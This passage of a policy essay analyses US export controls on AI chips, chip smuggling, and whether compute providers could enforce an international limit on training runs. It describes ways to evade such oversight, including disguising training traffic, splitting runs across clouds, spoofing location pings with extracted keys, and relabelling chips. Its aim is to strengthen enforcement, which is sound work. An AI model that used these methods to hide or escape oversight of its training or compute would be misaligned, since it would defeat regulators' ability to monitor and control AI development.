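Some exports need a government license no matter who the buyer is. Others need one only if the seller knows that the goods will go to a forbidden user or serve a forbidden purpose. The second kind of rule is closer to deputization, because the seller has to judge what someone else will do.

Under US regulations, a seller knows of a forbidden use if it is certain of that use or aware of a "high probability" of it. Officials can infer this awareness if the seller ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more.

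Suppose a furniture importer in Kuala Lumpur orders 100 servers containing 800 Nvidia H100 chips from a dealer in San Jose. The importer has never bought computers in bulk, offers to pay $25 million in advance and wants delivery to a freight company's warehouse. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls facts like these red flags. None of them is illegal, but a dealer who notices them has to ask who will use the servers and where. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the dealer should turn down the order or ask BIS for advice or a license.

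A dealer who asks proper questions but is convincingly lied to has a good defense if the offense depends on knowledge. But if the law required a license regardless of what the dealer knew, BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake.

AML law requires the Chicago bank to report a suspicion, but export law puts the dealer in San Jose under no general duty to tell BIS about an order it refused. The furniture importer can therefore go to a second dealer with a better story, and BIS may never hear of either attempt.

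### The foundry rule of January 2025

Whether a chip needs a license depends largely on its performance, which a designer may lie about to the foundry. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for a different Chinese company.

BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But a designer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some foundries' contracts also barred them from examining the design files, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from its design file anyway.

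The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise in one of three ways:

1. The designer is one that BIS has approved or that meets its conditions for "authorized" status.
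2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and confirms that the transistor count is low enough.
3. A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the count.

The first lists named 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. An unlisted designer can be authorized if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no parent company in China or another restricted place, and gives the foundry information about itself. Since April 2026 it must also have applied for approval, and its temporary status expires 180 days after it applies.

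For each authorized designer, the foundry completes a "Know Your Customer" form. The questions include whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before going ahead. Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, along with a description and the quantities of the restricted chips it sold.

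The reporting required of foundries is probably the closest that chip law comes to the duties of a bank. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries this duty because there are few of them and they serve many more designers, which is also a reason for choosing banks. The reports are more like a bank's reports of cash transactions than its reports of suspicious activity, since a foundry files them whether or not anything looks wrong.

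BIS also chose facts that the firms can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can confirm the number of transistors with the packager. A bank has no comparable way to confirm that a car wash is a genuine business. But the foundry can't learn from either fact who will eventually use the chip, so the rule mainly guards against dishonest designers.

### Guidance for vendors and an unfinished proposal for clouds

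In May 2025 BIS issued guidance for companies that sell finished AI chips and servers. It listed further red flags, such as a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. A seller could usefully ask the furniture importer about power, because at the 670 watts per chip mentioned earlier, 800 H100s would need more than half a megawatt, far more than an ordinary warehouse is likely to have.

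The guidance also warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a license if the seller knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Guidance creates no new offense, but a seller that overlooks a published red flag will have more trouble claiming that it saw no reason to ask.

Cloud companies nearly had to identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have had to ask all their customers to find out which were foreign. They would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks.

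The department never finalized the proposal. It rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first at the end of his first term, and Joe Biden signed the second, which covered AI training, in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. American cloud companies must still obey sanctions, but no general rule requires them to establish who is renting their chips.

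### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could usually rent one in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments on it. According to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also runs the American anti-money-laundering (AML) system, which has a similar structure to the rule.

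Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but more precisely, the rule still controls the chips and makes remote access a use that can require a license. It affects data centers that already have their chips, because the legal duty passes to whoever holds them. If an operator in Johor starts renting its chips to a Chinese company on a large scale, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

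BIS defines "significant" using total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The result is the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip performs twice as many of them per second. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 758 H100s, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000.

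The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Assuming the data centers have no other Chinese customers, the rule would probably work like this:

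| What one Chinese company rents | Combined TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in one data center | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s in one data center | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s in each of two linked data centers | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 700 H100s in each of five unlinked data centers | 11.1 million in each | No |

The company in the last row would have trouble using all 3,500 of its chips for one training run, but it could do five smaller runs. Even 758 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 days at full speed, or 39 days at a more realistic 40 percent. The American threshold may suit a policy aimed at the largest Chinese models, but an agreement with a limit of 10^24 would need a much lower threshold.

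BIS will review license applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social-media users see next, because it does not consider them the same threat. Data centers may have trouble policing this exemption, since a customer could use the same chips to recommend videos and, at other times, to train a language model.

Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21 to finish, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

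### Five countries on a list

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to an unauthorized buyer or place. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The dealer in San Jose would now need a license for the furniture importer's order even if nothing looked suspicious.

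BIS can add countries to its list of five. It also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip purchases. Like the FATF's grey list, this gives governments a reason to supervise their own companies. But the United States wrote the list and can change it alone. Malaysia did not take part in an evaluation, see a draft report or agree to an action plan that would get it off the list.

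### What industry objects to

Morrison Foerster expects companies to contest the threshold and the way BIS combines data centers. An operator with ten sites may not know which ones count as linked. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

Morrison Foerster also objects to the rule's treatment of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies, calling BIS's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". An operator that thought its rentals were lawful in 2025 could be investigated for them. The same uncertainty makes it riskier to come forward and apply for a license.

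BIS may also lack clear legal authority over cloud access. Congress wrote the export laws mainly for goods, software and technical information. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would cover cloud access explicitly, which would be less necessary if existing law clearly did so. Nvidia supports legislation of this kind.

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that loss is probably temporary, since operators can rent the chips to other customers. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training to data centers in China and use foreign ones to run finished models, which would give them a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

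Data centers, foundries and exporters must also check customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is difficult because a Singaporean company with a Singaporean director may have a parent company in Shenzhen.

### How many chips reach China

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

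SemiAnalysis gives a much higher total. Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That figure excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US limits. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, repeated the figure in December and called the smuggling undeniable.

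Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. At 670 watts each, it would be about 2.2 million. Both numbers exceed the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) gives a newer, more cautious estimate that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If the lawful stock is about a million H100-equivalents, the smuggled and rented chips would add up to slightly less than that. SemiAnalysis's figure for smuggling alone is higher. The two estimates could still be compatible if many of the smuggled chips are older and slower, or if a large share arrived in 2026.

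SemiAnalysis bases its figure on a model that tracks where every AI chip goes, and it sells access to that model, so outsiders can't easily check the calculation. The safest conclusion is that smugglers have moved at least tens of thousands of chips and possibly more than a million. The difference is important for American policy, because a million chips could support a large part of a country's AI industry. It matters less for an agreement with a limit of 10^24 operations, because even the lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, would be enough for ten forbidden runs at once.

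### Prosecutions and penalties

Smugglers have used fairly simple methods. In a Texas case that prosecutors announced in December 2025 as Operation Gatekeeper, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. They had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

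At $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of the median estimate for 2024. A handful of such cases could leave most of the trade unaffected.

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over a larger alleged scheme. According to the indictment, servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars went to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, inspections that only count servers do little to prevent diversion.

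The largest corporate penalties have involved other technology. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, settled for about $252 million in February 2026 over shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the chip found in Huawei's processor.

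For all but small sales, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. If a company makes a 50 percent margin on an illegal sale, the expected penalty exceeds its profit only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. For a dealer with a 10 percent margin, the threshold is 5 percent. The penalty therefore deters the sellers with the highest margins least, though they also have the most to lose if BIS bars them from exporting.

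### Nvidia before the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling (Grunewald). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senators also wanted to know how many chips had reached China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses the questions the hearing left unanswered.

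Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Journalists have reported suspicions that the company smuggled chips into China, and the Justice Department is investigating.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. But a company can be liable without believing that a customer is a smuggler, if it was aware of a high probability of smuggling and chose not to look further. Whether Nvidia ever met that standard depends on what its staff knew about each customer, which the hearing could not settle.

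The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. His claim is self-serving, but no bank can stop money laundering alone either, since each sees only its own customers.

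### Nvidia's new compliance program

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced an expansion of its compliance program. Its main technical measure is Fleet Intelligence, a tool introduced in 2025 that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will now require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use it if they are based outside the United States.

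The company will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, and it is applying the remote-access rule worldwide. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board, which has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence will report to the chief executive.

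The compliance officer's direct access to the board is a sensible protection against being overruled by the sales department. Nvidia had not yet filled the post when it made the announcement.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of those in use. The new requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, but the release omits the resellers and server makers through which many chips pass. Most of the program is also voluntary, so Nvidia could weaken it once Congress loses interest.

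### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps reveal illegal diversion.

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include inspections of the customer's data center, formal statements from companies about where their chips are, and "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

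A ping works because nothing travels faster than light. In an optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The smuggler could still cheat by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and using it to answer from another computer in Singapore, so the chip's hardware would have to protect that key well.

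The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who helped write the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

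The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations want the technology validated globally before the law takes effect. The group calls this a Catch-22, because companies would have to deploy the technology worldwide to validate it.

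The evidence favors the bill's supporters on whether a chip can report roughly where it is, since Fleet Intelligence already does something similar for 100,000 chips. The industry's caution is more reasonable on whether such reporting can resist a determined smuggler who owns the chip and can take it apart, which is harder than locating a cooperative customer's chips.

Reuters reported earlier that Foster originally wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft bill avoided anything resembling a mandatory kill switch. The bill barred features that could disable a chip without due process and left intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, for later study.

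Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections would be "periodic", so a company could move or hide things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, especially after the allegations about dummy servers. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who arrived unannounced, switched on a random sample of machines and checked each chip's identity.

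Congress has not yet passed the bill. Negotiators are considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which almost always becomes law. On the day of Huang's hearing, Scott backed including a group of chip measures in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Location checks would do nothing about remote access. A chip in Johor would pass every check even while a company in Shenzhen used it to train a model, so the bill complements the November rule but cannot replace it.

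### How these duties compare with a bank's

Chip companies now have substantial duties to identify their customers, but weaker duties to monitor and report them. Supervision is also limited. The Center for a New American Security found in 2025 that BIS had only one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region at the center of the smuggling cases.

Export control also has no equivalent of the FATF's mutual evaluations. The United States and 41 other countries coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and can exchange information but don't formally assess one another's enforcement. The members include Russia but not China, and they decide by consensus, so the arrangement is a poor place to start reviewing controls on AI chips.

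| | Banks under AML rules | Chip vendors and foundries | Cloud companies and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Check every customer and the owners of companies | Vendors check ownership and investigate red flags; foundries complete a form on authorized designers | Check whether customers have Chinese headquarters, parents or owners |
| Monitoring | Watch transactions for as long as the account is open | Little required after the sale; Nvidia makes some checks voluntarily | Notice when computing for covered companies passes the threshold |
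| Reporting | Report suspicions and large cash transactions | Foundries report quarterly on authorized designers; no general duty to report suspicions | Apply for licenses; no general duty to report suspicions |
| Supervision | Regular examinations by bank regulators | Licensing, some inspections and investigations by BIS | The same, but often in another country |
| Peer review | Mutual evaluations and public lists | None | None |

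## Could deputized compute providers enforce an international AI agreement?

The duties that American law places on chip companies and data centers mostly serve US policy toward China. An international agreement would need many governments to impose such duties and apply them to anyone who trained a forbidden model, including their own companies.

As of early December 2026, states have signed treaties on AI, but none seems to limit how large a model anyone may train. In 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to set up an intergovernmental AI body. Talks in Geneva on AI weapons ended on November 21 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press'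 *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments and companies still disagree about what the risks are and who should set the safeguards (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

Researchers have nonetheless worked out in some detail what compute providers could do if governments did agree.

### What the proposals ask of providers

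*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies check their largest customers as banks do. Microsoft, which would have to make such checks, had already called for something similar. The checks would be required for customers whose total computation reached a threshold, initially set near the level used for the largest models of the time. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could set alerts for when a customer reached 50 and then 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

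Providers would check the customer's directors, its beneficial owners, the purpose of the work and anyone the customer sublet the chips to. They would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company with unexplained funding, one from a country on the FATF's black list, or one that wanted far more computing power than the leading models needed. Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on export controls alone because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after it is sold.

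They also cite banking as a warning. American regulators did not at first enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securing models against theft, keeping records of who used how much computing power, verifying customers' identities and the kind of work they are doing, and enforcing the rules by restricting or cutting off customers who break them. Airlines do much the same when they keep passenger records, check passports and refuse boarding.

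Only the last two roles clearly amount to deputization. Security also matters to an agreement, because someone who steals a trained model gets the result of a large training run without doing any training that a provider could notice.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. A country would qualify if its laws met a common standard and its regulators enforced them, much as the FATF rates both technical compliance and effectiveness. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. If American officials find that a country does not supervise its airlines to the international standard, they can bar those airlines from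 the United States.

To earn a certificate, a country might have to license large models, the firms that train them and the data centers those firms use. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 1,000 chips for a data center and 10^24 operations for a model, which is also the draft treaty's limit. A licensed data center could not serve unlicensed firms and would have to report customers that trained large models. Small countries could ask the international organization to monitor firms for them.

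Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, focuses more on how the FATF grew beyond the G7 countries that created it. He hopes that the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 published principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023, could expand in the same way. National AI safety institutes would do the kind of technical work that financial intelligence units do now. He doubts that the grey list would carry over easily, because G7 members would first have to agree more closely on AI policy and data protection. The FATF also grew slowly. China joined in 2007, 18 years after the G7 founded the FATF, and an AI agreement that waited that long for China would probably be useless.

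*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the most ambitious of these proposals. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines customer checks with chip registers, audits, production quotas and limits built into the chips. The paper argues that a pause would probably collapse if any one of its three parts were missing: hardware limits, tracking of chips and users, and legal controls on production and sale.

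The case for deputizing providers rests on five premises:

1. Forbidden work has to pass through a few firms.
2. Those firms can recognize it.
3. They will act on what they see.
4. Governments will make them act.
5. The agreement can tolerate whatever still gets through.

### Whether forbidden work must pass through a few firms

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a developer that needs 100,000 chips has few places to get them. But a training run at the draft treaty's limit needs only about a thousand chips, and hundreds of smaller owners have that many. A developer could also buy the chips secondhand and avoid using a compute provider.

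The licensing plan by Trager and colleagues has this kind of gap. A data center with 900 chips would not need a license under their suggested threshold, but at full speed it could reach 10^24 operations in about 13 days. Trager and colleagues note that measuring a data center's total speed might work better, and that regulators should watch for groups of small centers working together.

Governments could lower the threshold to 100 chips. An unlicensed center would then need almost four months to reach the training limit, which would give investigators more time, but governments would have to license many more firms. Governments could instead set the training limit so high that only large firms could reach it. That would make the premise true, but the agreement would then permit many of today's most capable models.

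### How a provider would recognize a training run

Large training runs use computers in a fairly distinctive way. Thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, is busier when its users are awake and constantly sends them answers. Commercial providers often already collect data on chip use and network traffic to keep their machines running well, according to interviews with their staff by Heim and colleagues.

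They suggest that a provider begin by asking the few customers with enough chips for a large run what they are doing. Software would compare the answers with the pattern of activity, and staff would follow up on any mismatch. In one experiment they cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them.

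Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, ten of them forbidden, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of both the forbidden and the lawful jobs. It would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 lawful ones, so only about 2 percent of its alerts would be correct. The hypothetical bank had a similar rate, but a cloud company could phone the customer behind each alert, since there are only about 500 and each has spent a great deal of money.

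A customer could hide the contents of a run with "confidential computing," which encrypts code and data so that even the company that owns the machine can't read them. The provider would still know how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the rental time to find the most computation the customer could have done, and so clear most customers without seeing their data.

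The remaining customers could have passed the limit but say they trained nothing. About 130 chips could do 10^24 operations in 90 days, and many ordinary businesses need that many to run finished models. An agreement could make these customers prove that they did no training, much as the American foundry rule makes designers show that a chip isn't restricted. Confidential computing might help, because its hardware could certify facts about a job without revealing the code. Heim and colleagues considered this promising in 2024 but not yet proven in commercial use.

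Customers can also disguise a run by adding pointless network traffic or leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues think the wasted computing power might make this too expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. Expense is a weaker deterrent under the draft treaty, because a run at the treaty's limit costs about $560,000. A disguise that tripled the bill would bring it to about $1.7 million, which a determined developer could easily pay.

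Changes in how developers train models could make training harder to recognize even when developers don't disguise it. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce many attempts at a problem, so it looks more like running a chatbot than older kinds of training do.

A developer might also split the run across providers, for example by renting 1,000 chips for four days at each of three clouds and moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see only a third of the forbidden total, but it would also see 1,000 linked chips working at a rate that could reach the limit in twelve days. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate as well as the total for this reason.

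Their answer to developers splitting a run among many clouds at the same time depends on where the limit is. They argue that the next generation of models will need about ten times as much computation as today's largest. If the limit is just above today's largest models, a developer would then have to find more than ten clouds that could each handle a run as big as today's largest. But if a run at the draft treaty's limit were split equally among ten clouds, each would need only 100 chips.

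Egan and Heim suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists to each other. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. The method would still miss a developer who used a different name and a different nominal owner at each cloud.

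Providers could probably recognize a run on tens of thousands of chips unless the customer went to great expense to hide it. For runs near 10^24 operations, they would often have to rely on what the customer told them.

### Clouds that own or fund AI developers

A cloud company that reports a leading AI developer may lose one of its largest customers, while a bank that reports the Chicago dealer loses only a small one. The cloud company may also own part of the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that cloud companies and the developers they invest in have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from fast progress in AI.

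Suppose a cloud company's stake in a developer is worth $30 billion, and reporting a violation would halve its value. If the company stays silent, there is an even chance that the violation comes out anyway, in which case the stake loses the same $15 billion and the company also pays a penalty. Staying silent has the lower expected cost unless the penalty is more than $15 billion, about five times what TD Bank paid in 2024.

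Some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models in data centers they own, so there is no third party to deputize. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing so that a company could not escape them by claiming to have no customer, but the company would still be checking itself.

They suggest that governments could protect whistleblowers, inspect these companies directly, make their licenses depend on honest reporting and limit the partnerships that create the worst conflicts of interest. Financial regulators face a similar problem with industrial companies that own banks.

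A large run would also be harder to conceal than a bank's suspicion of a customer, which an employee can keep to herself. A run on 50,000 chips shows up in bills, electricity meters and engineers' logs, and hundreds of people may know about it. If one of them could earn a large award by telling a regulator, the company could not count on keeping the run secret.

Providers might be too willing to act against small customers. The provider in the earlier example turned away a lawful start-up in Nairobi for fear of a penalty. A deputized cloud company would therefore tend to be strict with start-ups and lenient with the developers most able to build a dangerous model, the opposite of what an agreement needs. Governments could partly correct this by leaving ordinary customers to the providers and inspecting the largest developers themselves.

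### When the government is the violator

Governments may be less willing to enforce an AI agreement than money-laundering rules, because most want to catch drug dealers but many want their own AI developers to succeed. Heim and colleagues expect some countries to attract AI companies with light rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. A government might also train a forbidden model itself, in which case its compute provider would be reporting the violation to the government responsible for it.

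Trager and colleagues try to give governments a reason to enforce the rules against others. International penalties often fail because each state hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing them. Under their plan, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified countries, which would make enforcement the default. If Norway kept selling chips to a country that had lost its certificate, Norway could lose its own.

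Heim and colleagues describe a similar "club", in which only countries that supervised their compute providers could buy the most advanced chips. They compare this with access to the American banking system, which depends partly on whether a country complies with the FATF's standards. The club would work only while its members stayed ahead in making chips, and it might damage the American chip industry.

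Either plan could put strong pressure on a country like Norway, but the United States and China are much harder to pressure. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to refuse American AI and many of the products made with it, at great cost to their own businesses. The FATF faces the same problem in following up its 2026 evaluation of the United States. Trager and colleagues accept that their stricter plan might collapse if a few large markets left it. They also observe that the leading powers' interests differ more on AI than on aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons.

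These differences may be growing, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests. Each country also has reason to fear what the other would do with providers' reports. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

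Other states would still have some power over a large violator. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory for its AI chips, and all three suppliers could in principle stop deliveries. That would limit growth in American computing capacity but would not affect the millions of chips already in American data centers.

A cloud company with data centers in 30 countries has to obey 30 governments and employs people in all of them. A government that wanted to use the company for a secret training run would probably have to do it within its own borders. That might also help enforcement, because other states would have fewer places to watch.

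Military work is the largest gap. Trager and colleagues leave out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. They hope rules for civilian AI can be a trial. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves governments free to move forbidden runs to military sites.

This premise seems the weakest of the five. Deputized firms can help a government enforce an agreement more widely than it could alone, but they can do little if the government doesn't want to enforce it.

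### How many leaks an agreement could survive

Suppose an agreement gives each forbidden run a 90 percent chance of being detected before it finishes. If ten developers try independently, the chance that all ten are caught is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent.

| Chance of detecting each attempt | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
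|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Catching 90 percent of launderers would be a great success for banks. If nine of ten drug dealers failed to launder their money, society would suffer roughly a tenth of the harm, because the harm from each dealer is mostly separate. A strict AI agreement may need to prevent even a single success. To keep the chance of even one success in ten attempts below 5 percent, compute providers would need a detection rate of about 99.5 percent.

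Whether one forbidden model would defeat an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments want to slow AI development so that schools and employers have time to adjust, one such model does limited damage. The same is true if they want to stop a rival's army from using thousands of advanced models, since the rival would need a lot of computing power to run them.

A single violation could be disastrous if the forbidden model could help people make biological weapons, or if its developers could lose control of it. A violation would also matter much more if the developer published the model or someone stole it, because others could then copy it without training their own. The draft treaty aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, so it can tolerate very few violations.

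A run just over the limit need not be dangerous, because governments can set the limit well below the level that worries them. If a dangerous model took 100 times the permitted computation, a developer would need 100,000 chips for twelve days or 1,000 chips for more than three years, and either would be much easier to detect than a run at the limit. However, better algorithms reduce this margin every year.

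Fear of detection would also reduce the number of attempts. A developer that faces a 90 percent chance of failure and a $1 billion penalty should expect to lose money unless success is worth more than $9 billion. Those odds would deter many companies. They might not deter a government, which would be hard to force to pay, or a company that expected its model to be worth trillions.

The attempts also wouldn't be fully independent. Suppose all ten developers used the same trick, and there was a 90 percent chance that providers already knew how to spot it. All ten would succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success would be only 10 percent. But developers would learn from one another's failures. If the first nine each tried a different method and got caught, the tenth would know nine methods to avoid.

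### Inspectors and controls built into chips

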